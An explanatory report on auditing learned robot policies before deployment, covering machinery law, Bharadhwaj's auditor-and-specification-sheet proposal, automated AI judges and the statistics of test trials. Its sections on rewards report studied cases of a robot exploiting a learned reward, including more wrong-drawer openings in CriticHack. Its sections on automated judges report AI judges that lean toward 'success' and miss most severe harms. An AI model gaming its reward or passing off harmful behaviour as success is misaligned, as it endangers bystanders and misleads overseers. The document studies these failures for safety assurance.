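# Auditing Learned Robot Behaviour for Safe Deployment

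## Learned robot behaviour and the three parts of its assurance

Most robots now at work repeat movements that an engineer programmed. A growing number instead run on a learned policy, a trained model that turns the robot's sensor readings, and often a spoken or written instruction, into movements. Because these movements aren't written down beforehand, nobody can check them line by line, and a company that wants to sell or use such a robot needs other grounds for calling it safe. Three measures can together supply those grounds: an audit before release, documentation for the people who use the robot, and restrictions on where the robot may operate and for what purposes.

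Most robots in use are still programmed machines. About five million industrial robots were operating in factories in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes most deployed robots as single-purpose units for jobs such as spray-painting cars, and the more versatile AI robots as still "glitchy".

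Robots sold for work outside the factory are more likely to meet people. The federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that makers sold almost 250,000 of these professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before. Nearly half of them move goods; others guide visitors or clean floors. The federation also counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids, which mostly still do specialised jobs and often need a person to steer them remotely. These counts are only a rough guide to how many robots work around people, because they come from a sample of 238 suppliers and the federation does not scale them up to the whole industry. They also do not separate robots that run learned policies from robots that don't. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that safety standards lag behind the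 technology.

### Two ways to train a policy

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of water across a table, past a laptop, and hand it to a person. The task combines two examples from *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (2021), a short paper in which Bharadhwaj urged roboticists to audit learned robots before deploying them. For a conventional robot, an engineer would fix the positions of the cup, the laptop and the hand and program a path between them. The robot would follow that path every time and fail obviously if someone moved the cup.

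In reinforcement learning, the designer specifies a reward instead of a path. The reward is a function R(s, a) that assigns a number to each action a in each state s. The robot attempts the task many times, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward per attempt. The simplest reward for the cup is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. A policy that spills water on the laptop but delivers the cup still earns 1. As Bharadhwaj points out, a sensible person might push the electronics aside before lifting the cup, but nothing in a reward for delivery leads a robot to do so. The designer can add terms to the reward, but each one covers only a failure that somebody has already thought of. With a penalty for spills, for example, the robot might carry the cup level all the way and then drop it in front of the person, because the reward leaves out the handover.

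In imitation learning, the robot copies demonstrations. A person performs the task, often by steering the arm, and the system records at each moment the camera image I, the position s of the robot's hand, the instruction L and the small movement ΔA that followed. Training then brings the policy f close to the demonstrated movements by minimising the sum of ‖f(I, s, L) − ΔA‖² over all recorded moments. If people kept the cup level and went round the laptop, the policy will tend to do the same without anyone having to define these precautions. But the formula measures only closeness to the recordings. If the laptop stood on the left in all of them, the policy may have learned to swing right, which would not avoid a laptop on the right. Some methods combine imitation with reinforcement learning by inferring a reward from demonstrations and then training the policy to maximise it.

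According to *AnyCamVLA* (2026), developers build today's vision-language-action models by taking a model pretrained on images and text from the internet and training it further on recordings of robot movements. The pretraining lets one policy attempt instructions in ordinary language and handle objects and scenes missing from the robot recordings, without separate engineering for each task.

### Why classical machine safety does not carry over

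The safety of conventional machinery depends on someone being able to list in advance what the machine will do, and on people staying out of its way while it does it. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), reflects both conditions. Its Annex III requires the manufacturer to determine the machine's limits, including foreseeable misuse, identify the hazards it may generate, estimate each risk from the severity and probability of injury, and then reduce that risk. The protections it describes include devices that keep people from reaching parts that are in motion.

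A robot that hands over a cup has to move within a person's reach. The annex allows for machines that share a space with people, and it contains rules that closely fit this task: nothing the machine holds may fall, and a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" may not act beyond its defined task and movement space. These rules specify the required result, but the manufacturer still has to find out whether a given policy achieves it, and the list of behaviours needed to do so is missing.

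A large policy consists of hundreds of millions or billions of numerical weights, and no group of them can be read as a rule such as "tilt the cup when the laptop is near". Formal verification could avoid the need to read the weights by proving mathematically that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated range, but *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) notes that its tools remain effective only for small networks with few inputs. The paper proposes a partial solution. Requirements such as avoiding collisions or staying inside a workspace depend on a few simple signals, such as distances from a laser scanner, so developers can split the policy and verify the part that handles those signals.

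Keeping electronics dry is not a requirement of that kind. Lee, Guo and Kavraki (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation*, use almost the same scene, in which a robot carrying water directly above a laptop satisfies every collision constraint but still puts the laptop at risk. To prove the cup robot safe, someone would have to define a full cup, a vulnerable object and a spill in terms of camera images. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) surveys ongoing research on proofs for learned policies, along with what it calls less formal but practical techniques, which monitor the robot while it runs or search for cases in which it fails.

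A robot that passes its tests in the laboratory often behaves differently elsewhere, which limits testing as a substitute for proof. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a policy and those in which it is used, and it can be slight. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how rotating the camera affects a robot's performance. They trained two vision-language-action models, Physical Intelligence's π0 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, to do five household tasks with a real arm, including picking up a cup and placing it in a bowl. Each task had 100 training demonstrations from each of five camera positions. They then rotated each of three test cameras around the robot by up to 15 degrees and ran 20 trials for each combination of task, angle and camera. Each trial was one run of a task from start to finish, scored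 afterwards.

| Camera turned by | π0, cup task | π0, mean of five tasks | GR00T N1.7, cup task | GR00T N1.7, mean of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 68.3% | 63.3% | 46.7% | 64.7% |
| 5° | 61.7% | 53.3% | 33.3% | 52.0% |
| 10° | 56.7% | 39.3% | 28.3% | 35.7% |
| 15° | 23.3% | 16.0% | 16.7% | 14.7% |

On the cup task, π0 fell from 41 successes in 60 trials to 14. A cleaner could turn a camera that far by bumping it, and a classical risk assessment would be unlikely to list this as a change to the machine. As a remedy, Li and colleagues built a version of each model that estimates the camera's position. This raised the mean success rates across the five tasks at 15 degrees to 29.3% and 33.0%, so the models still failed about two times in three.

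Success rates are an imperfect guide to safety, though. A robot that never lifts the cup and a robot that empties it over the laptop both score zero, but only the second does damage. The table shows that behaviour changes sharply under a small shift, but it is still unclear how much of that change is dangerous.

Not every shift does much harm. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested policies in simulation under 19 kinds of change. For π0.5, a successor to π0, altered colours, textures, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions lowered success by only about 8% on average in one-armed tasks and 10% in two-armed ones. Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning lowered it more, by about 19% and 24%. A smaller policy without internet pretraining lost under 1% to rewording, but Morgan and colleagues suspect that it ignores the instruction. Robustness scores in general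 can mislead in this way, because a policy can look steady when it is ignoring something it should respond to. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) also found uneven effects in two other models, where large shifts of the image and changes to the robot's starting position could seriously harm performance, while diffuse lighting mattered little.

A policy may cope with a new tablecloth but fail after a nudge to the camera, and its user can't easily predict which changes will make it fail. Theory helps little because, as Bharadhwaj notes, the mathematical bounds on deep networks' performance under distribution shift are largely trivial (they permit almost any error rate), and stronger guarantees hold only in restricted settings. Even without distribution shift, errors add up because robots act so often. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements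 a day makes 100 mistakes a day.

### The order of protective measures

EU machinery law ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard. Under section 1.1.2(b) of Annex III to the European Union regulation, the manufacturer must apply three principles in the order given:

1. eliminate the hazard or, if that is not possible, minimise the risk through the design itself;
2. take protective measures against the risks that design cannot eliminate;
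3. inform users of the residual risk, meaning what remains because the protective measures fall short, and of any training or protective equipment they need.

For the cup robot, design might mean using a cup with a sealed lid or a table with no electronics on it. Either works no matter how badly the policy behaves, which is a great advantage when nobody can fully predict what it will do.

Protective measures act on the robot's movements. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* describes a 2024 safety filter that checks and corrects an arm's commands 45 times a second and limits how fast the gripper may rotate while it holds a cup of water. The median rotation speed fell by 75% with the limit active. The filter does not apply this limit to a dry sponge. Lee and colleagues instead plan the robot's path using a risk assigned to every point around the laptop. The risk is highest above the laptop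 and is reduced where something stands between it and the cup. If the straight line from cup to laptop measures 20 centimetres but the shortest open path round a shelf measures 40, the risk weight halves, and the longer path reduces the risk further. In three simulated household scenes, the resulting paths exposed objects to less risk than paths planned only to avoid collisions, though the simulator and the researchers supplied the objects' positions and names. A robot in a kitchen would have to recognise the laptop and the water for itself. The filter also depends on correct recognition, and gives no protection against a spill if the robot mistakes a full cup for an empty one.

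Information comes last because it changes neither the robot nor its surroundings. A warning in the manual that the robot may spill liquids protects a laptop only if somebody reads it, remembers it at the right moment and moves the laptop. A bystander, a person near the robot who neither operates it nor received its documentation, cannot act on a warning they have not seen. A learned policy adds a further difficulty because the manufacturer can warn only of the residual risks it has found.

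### Audit, documentation and restriction

An audit is a structured check of the robot's behaviour against stated requirements, to decide whether and how anyone may use it. Documentation describes for users what the robot can do, its limits and the remaining risks. A restriction confines the robot to an operating domain, which is a stated set of places, conditions and tasks. For example, a restriction might allow the robot to carry only closed cups, or bar it from carrying items over desks.

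Only the restriction acts on the risk directly. An audit might establish that the cup robot spills more often once its camera has moved, but the laptop is no safer until somebody retrains the policy, fixes the camera in place or bans open cups. Documentation can tell the user about the finding, but it comes last in the legal order of safety measures. In 2021, Bharadhwaj proposed combining audits with documentation. Human auditors would score the robot on each task, and the robot would come with a specification sheet listing the scores, leaving the user to decide where it was good enough to use.

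## The 2021 proposal for human auditors and a specification sheet

Bharadhwaj made this proposal in a six-page paper for the 2021 Conference on Robot Learning. The paper has no experiments, and Bharadhwaj offers it as a starting point. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on AI audits, lists the paper.

### Safety and compliance

The auditors check whether the robot's behaviour is safe and compliant. Bharadhwaj defines safe behaviour as behaviour with guarantees against catastrophic failures that would harm the robot or the people and objects around it. Compliant behaviour fits social norms and what people want from the robot. Spilling water over the laptop is a safety failure, while Bharadhwaj counts dropping the cup at the handover as a compliance failure.

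Engineers already had some tools for safety. Control theory can prove that certain robots never enter a forbidden state, and some training methods add constraints that keep a robot away from such states. Bharadhwaj objects that these constraints are usually simple checks, such as whether the robot has fallen over. A check for compliance is harder to write because somebody must first state what people want, and people are bad at turning their preferences into an exact objective. They find it easier to recognise bad behaviour, so the audit includes human judges.

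The line between the two properties is blurry. Dropping a plastic cup of cold water is a nuisance, but dropping a glass of hot tea can injure someone. Whether a clumsy handover is a safety problem depends on how bad its consequences are, which the proposed scoring does not account for.

### Marking the trajectory

The auditors write specifications for the robot. The robot then attempts each task under controlled variations of the task and its surroundings, and stops when it classifies the task as complete. The auditors divide its trajectory, the record of everything it did in the trial, into stretches of time. They give a stretch a tick if the behaviour was both safe and compliant, and a cross otherwise. The score for the task is the number of ticks divided by the total number of ticks and crosses.

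Marking the whole trajectory can catch problems that a check of the result would miss, and later measurements suggest that there are many. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu et al., 2026) replayed simulated trials and tested them against eight kinds of limit, including a contact force of 200 newtons and a displacement of 5 millimetres for objects the robot should leave alone. Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of their tabletop trials but broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of them. These are not rates of injury, because moving such an object by 6 millimetres counts as a violation. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan et al., 2026) labelled about 2,300 video recordings of real robots. Among the successful trials, 38.9% included a harmful event, a repeated attempt at some step, or both.

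Bharadhwaj doesn't specify how to combine the auditors' marks, and the choice can change the score. If three auditors each reject ten of 100 stretches, with no overlap, a majority vote on each stretch rejects none and the robot scores 1.00. Averaging the three auditors' scores gives 0.90.

### Auditors in the training loop

The proposal also involves the auditors in training, a stage Bharadhwaj calls verified training. The robot learns by reinforcement from a reward function R, and the auditors mark its behaviour after every interval Δt. If they mark it with a cross, another function from a set they prepared beforehand replaces R, and training continues.

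For the cup robot, R might at first give 1 point for a delivered cup. If the auditors see a spill, they could switch to a reward that subtracts points for tilting the cup. If the robot drops the cup at the handover, they could switch to one that gives points only once the person is holding it. The auditors therefore don't have to cover every failure in one formula in advance, but they still need a suitable replacement ready for whatever goes wrong. A cross alone isn't enough to identify that replacement, because it could mean a spill or a rude gesture, and the paper gives no rule for choosing.

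Bharadhwaj adds two precautions. The interval Δt should be long enough for the policy to learn something from each reward before the next switch. Because the auditors will probably change the reward later, the robot could also keep a probability distribution over the reward's parameters, draw several rewards from it and train one policy on each. When training ends, the auditors score every task again, and those final scores go on the sheet.

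### The specification sheet

Bharadhwaj illustrates the sheet that would accompany the robot with scores for three unnamed tasks:

| Task | Share of stretches with a tick | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.87 | ± 0.11 |
| Second | 0.52 | ± 0.08 |
| Third | 0.67 | ± 0.12 |

The ± figure in the first row is the standard deviation across auditors, so it measures how much they disagreed. It does not mean that the robot will behave acceptably between 76% and 98% of the time. If three auditors watch the same 100 stretches and accept 98, 87 and 76 of them, the entry is 0.87 ± 0.11. If all three accept 87, the entry is 0.87 ± 0.00, even if the robot has attempted the task only once. Estimating future behaviour would require a confidence interval, which depends on the number of trials, and the sheet omits that number.

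Disagreement among auditors is still worth reporting, and how much they disagree depends heavily on the question they have to answer. In *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), three annotators watched 100 episodes in hazardous household scenes. A description of the possible harm appeared beside each video, and they only had to decide whether that harm occurred. Their agreement was 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The annotators in *RoboGaze* (2026) had the broader task of looking for failures in 914 AI-generated robot videos. Their agreement was 0.74 on whether a clip contained a failure, but only 0.58 on how severe the failure was.

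A larger pool of auditors makes their average rating steadier. In *BOT-Scale*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate the quality of 800 robot trials, and the eight-person average had a reliability of 0.951. But adding auditors doesn't help with events that none of them can see. *SafeStage* (2026) uses human labels as a consistency check rather than as ground truth, because brief contacts and small clearance violations are hard to spot on video.

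### What the average hides

Suppose one robot scalds somebody in one stretch out of 100 and behaves perfectly in the other 99, so it scores 0.99. Another robot lets a harmless drip fall in ten stretches out of 100 and scores 0.90. A user who compares the two sheets will choose the first robot because its score is higher, even though it is more dangerous.

The score also depends on how finely the auditors divide the trajectory. If the first robot's trial lasts 100 seconds and the auditors use ten-second stretches, the same scald lowers its score to 0.90. A robot that waits motionless for another 100 seconds would raise its score without becoming any safer.

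Weighting harms by severity can rank two deliveries correctly, but averaging over many trials can reverse the order again. Navasardyan and colleagues give a completed task 5 points and subtract 0.5 if the worst harm was minor or 2 if it was severe. (They also subtract up to 1 point for repeated attempts, and unfinished tasks start lower.) A delivery with a scald then scores 3, and one with drips scores 4.5. But a robot with one scald in 100 otherwise clean deliveries averages 4.98, while a robot that drips in ten of its 100 deliveries averages 4.95.

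Fan and colleagues report frequency and severity separately. For each limit that a robot breaks, they divide the excess by the distance from the limit to a level they consider severe, and cap the result at 1. With a limit of 200 newtons and a severe level of 400, a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and a contact of 500 newtons scores 1, whereas a pass-or-fail check would treat them alike. Each trial is scored by its worst violation. Among nine policies tested in simulated kitchens, π0 had the lowest share of trials that succeeded but included a violation, at 12.3%, but the highest average severity. A buyer who looked only at frequency would therefore have picked the policy whose violations were the most severe on average. The simulated scenes contain no people, and the limits do not cover burns or actual spills.

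Xue and colleagues instead let anyone see what lowered a score. Their system subtracts a fixed penalty for each kind of deviation it detects, such as a misplaced object or a collision. But they set each penalty by how often the deviation accompanied a failed task in 4,000 reference trials, so a scald that does not interrupt the delivery would lower the score only slightly. The simplest remedy for an audit may be to list the number of severe events, and what they were, next to the average.

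The sheet is also organised by task, but much of a learned policy's behaviour depends on where it works. Although Bharadhwaj asks for tests under varied conditions, the sheet combines the results for each task into a single score. That score would either average over a drop in performance like the one Li and colleagues caused by turning the camera, or miss it.

The proposal also sets no pass mark. An average of 0.87 may be tolerable for a robot that wipes tables with a sponge and far too low for one that serves tea. Bharadhwaj leaves the user to decide whether the score is high enough. But the user did not see the stretches that received crosses and may not know how to interpret the fraction, a concern that later studies of such documents support.

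### Replacing the human auditors

Bharadhwaj concedes that the scheme as described would not be practical. People cannot watch a robot for the hours or days that training takes, so the process has to require less human effort and be partly automated.

This has become much easier for trials that test whether a robot completes its task. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparing one robot policy with its rivals took more than 2,500 trials and 100 hours of human labour. It presents a system that runs a real robot arm around the clock. A model trained on about 1,000 images decides from the camera whether each trial succeeded, and a second policy, trained on about 100 demonstrations, puts the objects back. The system completed about 500 trials a day with three human interventions, and cut supervision time by more than 99%. Building it for a new task takes one to three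 hours of human work. The model that scores the trials checks only the final state, so it would pass a robot that spilled water on the way if the spill left no visible trace.

A general-purpose vision-language model can judge different robot tasks without a new classifier for each. The simplest method is to show the model the instruction and some frames from the video and ask whether the robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models this way on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a model specifically for this judgement and compared it with leading commercial ones. *OSCAR* (2026) checked a model judge on 100 recordings of real robots.

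*PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a step in which the judge writes down what success would require in the particular scene, with the help of an AI-generated picture of the goal, before it looks at the final camera images. Simulators' built-in tests can be cruder. One passed a robot that had left a mug lying on its side under a coffee dispenser. Over 6,500 trials, these built-in tests agreed with human labels only 69.1% of the time.

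| Source | Judge | What it judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | PROVE | Success in simulated household tasks | 96.8% |
| Lyu and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol, simple prompt | The same tasks | 86.1% |
| Chen | RoboJev | Success, robot type included in its training | 95.2% |
| Chen | RoboJev | Success, laboratories new to it | 78.2% |
| Chen | GPT-6 Astra | The same new laboratories | 77.8% |
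| Navasardyan and colleagues, *FailBench* | Gemini 3 Flash, the best of 13 | Success across many sources | 77% |
| *OSCAR* | Vision-language model | Success on real robots | 78% |

The figures from Chen and *FailBench* are balanced accuracies, the mean of the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 50%. Judges did well on the robots and scenes for which their developers had built them and got roughly one case in five wrong elsewhere. No model in *FailBench* exceeded 60% on assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts really touch. Models in *FailBench* tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous, whereas the judge in *OSCAR* missed about a third of real successes. A company would have to check its judge against human judgements on its own robot before relying on it. Even Chen's human labeller could not decide the outcome in 65 of 200 videos that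 other robot builders had published.

Judging whether a robot succeeded is also easier than detecting harm. In *RoboGrade*, the strongest judge, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 89.7% balanced accuracy on whether the robot completed the task, but correctly classified only 34.1% of the clips with severe harm. Part of that shortfall comes from strict scoring, which also required judges to place the event to within about three seconds. Sparse video frames are another likely cause. Chen warns that a judge that sees ten frames of a trial can miss a spill between two of them, and that high average accuracy doesn't make it a safety monitor.

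Automatic judges do far better when the harm is defined in advance. In *Look Before You Jump In*, the judge agreed with the majority of the annotators on 98 of 100 episodes. The automatic evaluators in *SafeStage*, which check simulated trials against a safety requirement for each task, found 98.8% of the trials that people had marked unsafe, and people agreed with 95.8% of their alarms. But judges that rely on a list of harms share a weakness with hand-written rewards, because they can't be expected to report a harm that nobody listed, whereas a human auditor might.

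A model and human reviewers can divide the work of labelling. For *RoboGrade*, GPT-6.1 Sol drafted all the labels, and people reviewed the recordings where it was uncertain, contradicted an earlier label or contradicted itself. They also checked a sample of 400 unflagged labels, and 90% of the sampled recordings needed no change. This saves people much of the watching, but errors in one in ten unflagged recordings are a lot if they concern scalds.

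### Better rewards and steadier training

Bharadhwaj thinks the most important difficulty is supplying good replacement rewards. Since then, researchers have trained models to produce rewards. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) built a model that scores a trial's progress from 1 to 5, and used it to train a real robot arm. The arm's success rate at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% when a person gave the rewards. For opening a drawer, it rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person gave the rewards. Each figure rests on 20 trials, but the gains are too large to be due to chance.

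A learned reward can also teach the wrong behaviour while the success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using a published reward model, Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of trials in which the robot failed by opening a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a real arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training with Robometer, and to 10.0% after training on task completion.

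Luo and colleagues analyse training that rewards good scores but penalises departures from the original policy. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(r/β), where r is the outcome's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For example, a robot might open the right drawer in 20% of trials, a wrong one in 15% and none in 65%. If the reward model gives these outcomes 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2, training with β = 0.5 changes their shares to about 38%, 26% and 37%. The reward model ranks the outcomes correctly, but the robot still opens the wrong drawer more often after training, because that outcome scores far higher than opening no drawer.

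Luo and colleagues found a fix for this case. They rescored each trial on images altered to put every object the instruction does not mention back in its original place, and the increase in wrong-drawer failures almost disappeared. The result also supports Bharadhwaj's final round of human marking, because a human auditor would see the wrong drawer open, while a model that had already supplied the reward could make the same mistake again if it were used to judge the trial.

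Bharadhwaj's remaining worry is that changing the reward disturbs learning, since neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on something new. The evidence on today's robot models is mixed. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) found severe forgetting when a model trained on one set of real-robot demonstrations after another, and reduced it by mixing in stored examples from earlier sets. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) and *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning, reached more optimistic conclusions. All three papers study learning new skills in sequence, so they are only indirectly relevant to changing the reward for a single task.

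Developers can also avoid the swap. Fan and colleagues ran π0.5 through 1,600 simulated trials, labelled each using their safety limits, and formed 607 pairs of successful trials that began in the same position but differed in safety. They then trained the policy to prefer the safer trial in each pair. The share of trials without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The labels serve the same purpose as Bharadhwaj's ticks and crosses, but training uses them all at once, after the trials are over, and nobody has to sit beside the robot. Because the same limits determined both the training labels and the final scores, the improvement covers only harms that those limits describe.

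## What a number of test trials can show about failure rates

Each score on a specification sheet comes from a limited number of trials, so it may differ a good deal from the robot's true success rate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most studies report success rates from only 20 to 40 trials on a real robot.

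Suppose the cup robot delivers the cup in 17 of 20 trials. Its observed success rate is 0.85, but a somewhat better or worse robot could easily have produced the same result. The exact binomial interval gives the range of true rates that remain plausible. It starts from the probability of exactly k successes in n independent trials, which is the number of orders in which those successes could occur, multiplied by the probability of any one order:

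P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here p is the true success rate and C(n, k) is the number of orders in which k successes can occur in n trials. A robot with p = 0.7 would succeed at least 17 times in about 11% of such audits, so 0.7 is plausible. A robot with p = 0.5 would do so in about 0.1% of them. The lower end of the 95% interval is the success rate at which the probability of 17 or more successes is 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which the probability of 17 or fewer is 2.5%.

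| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.62 to 0.97 |
| 85 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.91 |
| 850 of 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.83 to 0.87 |

After 20 trials, the robot's true failure rate may be anywhere from about one in 30 deliveries to more than one in three. Running ten times as many trials narrows this range to roughly a third of its width.

Even small samples can reveal large effects. π0 attempted the cup task 60 times before Li and colleagues turned the camera by 15 degrees and 60 times after. The intervals for its success rate are 0.55 to 0.80 before the turn and 0.13 to 0.36 after, so chance is a very poor explanation for the drop.

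### Trials without a failure

For serious harms, an auditor hopes to see no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The table below applies it to Rachman and colleagues' hypothetical robot, which makes 10,000 movements a day. Each movement counts as one trial. The last column uses about 500 trials a day, the pace of Zhou and colleagues' automated arm.

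| Trials, all clean | Failure rate is below | Errors a day this still allows | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,390 | 1 hour |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 | 14 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 6 days |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every ten days | 600 days |

Three hundred trials without a failure are not enough to tell a flawless robot from one that makes 100 mistakes a day.

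It is safer to count trials than the movements within them, because one problem, such as a displaced camera, can affect every movement in a trial. Counting movements would make the table look too pessimistic. If each of the 300 trials consisted of 20 movements, the auditor would have seen 6,000 movements without an error, and the bound would fall to 0.05%, or five errors a day. That bound would be valid only if the movements failed independently.

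The bound also depends on the auditor deciding the number of trials beforehand. To show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, 299 trials without a failure are enough. A test planned from the start to allow one failure needs 473. If an auditor who planned 299 trials sees one failure and runs another 174 to apply the larger test, an unsafe robot gets a second chance to pass. A robot with a true failure rate of exactly 1% passes the original test 5.0% of the time, but 7.6% of the time with this extension. Allowing a further extension, to 628 trials with two failures, raises this to 9.3%.

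Developers can build the no-failure bound into training. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, did this in simulation for a cart that balances a pole and for a small drone. Their procedure samples starting positions and disturbances at random and checks whether the policy stays within its limits. A policy passes when there is 99% confidence that violations occur in at most 1% of scenarios. By the formula above, with 0.01 in place of 0.05, this takes 459 clean scenarios. If a scenario fails, the procedure adds it to the training set, retrains the policy and restarts verification from zero, since the earlier clean scenarios tested a different policy. Policies trained with more common forms of reinforcement learning failed the same check, with violations in 2.6% to 47.6% of scenarios.

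The 99% confidence applies to a single verification attempt. A developer who submits 50 versions, each with a failure rate just above 1%, has about a 40% chance of having at least one pass. An auditor should therefore ask how many versions failed before the one reported.

### Hours in service

Companies also cite the hours their robots have already worked. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The article does not mention injuries, so for this calculation we assume there were none.

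For events that can happen at any moment, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), where λ is the average number of events per hour. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper bound on λ of about 3/T, which is the rule of three again. With T = 65,000, the upper bound on the injury rate would be about one per 22,000 hours.

That is a weak result for a large fleet. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) reports that Agility's chief business officer speaks of putting 150 robots into a warehouse, and that the company hopes its next model can work more than 20 hours a day. At 20 hours each, 150 robots would run for a combined 3,000 hours a day. Even a perfect record over 65,000 hours would be compatible with about one injury a week in that warehouse.

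The record is weaker still for work close to people, because Agility's earlier models had to operate behind physical barriers. A barrier keeps people out of reach however the robot moves, so a dangerous robot could also have completed those hours without injuring anyone. For this work, T should count only hours spent among people without a barrier. If that number is close to zero, 3/T sets no useful limit.

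The hours behind barriers could still provide evidence if the company counted other events, such as falls and dropped loads, which can be observed with nobody nearby. As a start, it could also record how often the robot ended up where a colleague might have stood. That record would not show how the robot reacts to people, though, since there were none in its way.

### Stopping early when comparing two policies

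Auditors often need to compare failure rates rather than measure an absolute rate, for example to find out whether a retrained policy is worse than its predecessor. Evaluators usually fix the number of trials, run them all and apply a statistical test once. Sequential tests let them check the results after every trial and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without the higher error rate that comes from adding trials to an ordinary test after seeing its results.

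*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a test of this kind for trials that either succeed or fail. The evaluator first chooses the maximum number of trials and the acceptable probability of a false conclusion, say 5%. For every possible count of successes at every stage, STEP sets in advance whether to continue or to stop and name the better policy. It spreads the acceptable error probability evenly over the planned stages, so that the total stays within the chosen limit even though the results are checked repeatedly.

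On a real two-armed robot, a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials, and a version trained for longer succeeded in 92%. STEP could have shown that the longer-trained version was better after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen. Smaller differences take more trials to detect. Two openly available robot models put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, and STEP could not establish which was better. A conventional calculation suggests that about 490 trials of each model would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

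Some of this effort comes from scoring trials only as success or failure. A robot that finishes nine-tenths of a task then scores the same as one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, therefore designed N-SCORE, a sequential test that accepts any score between 0 and 1. It starts with an evidence value of 1. After each pair of trials, one per policy, it multiplies the evidence by 1 plus a stake times the difference between the new policy's score and the old one's:

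new evidence = old evidence × (1 + ξ × (r_new − r_old))

The stake ξ lies between 0 and 1 and may depend only on earlier trials. With ξ = 0.5, the evidence grows by a factor of 1.5 if the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, and by a factor of 1.2 if the new policy leads by 0.4 in partial credit. If the new policy is no better, the evidence does not grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An evaluator who waits for 20 before declaring an improvement can therefore check the evidence as often as they like without raising the risk of a false positive above 5%.

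Snyder and Badithela's team applied both tests to data from LBM 1.0, a large study of robot models connected with the Toyota Research Institute. The study compared a policy trained on a single task with one trained on many tasks and then adapted to that task. On real robots, the original comparison used 50 trials per policy on each of five tasks, 500 in total. STEP, using success or failure, would have needed 376 of those trials and settled the comparison on two tasks. N-SCORE, using six to eight grades of partial completion, would have needed 286 and settled it on four.

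These savings are harder to get when harm is rare. An auditor could give N-SCORE a severity score instead of a progress score, but a pair of trials that both end safely leaves the evidence unchanged. Since each pair can at most double the evidence, the worse robot has to cause severe harm at least five times before the evidence passes 20. At one such event per 100 trials, that takes about 500 trials of each robot, even if the safer one never fails.

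Ranking many policies adds another source of error. Seven policies form 21 pairs, and a test that is wrong 5% of the time per pair will often get at least one pair wrong. The standard correction divides the permitted error equally among the pairs, which makes each comparison slower. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead reassigns a pair's share of the error to the undecided pairs once that pair is settled. In a comparison of four policies, this cut the number of real trials by about half.

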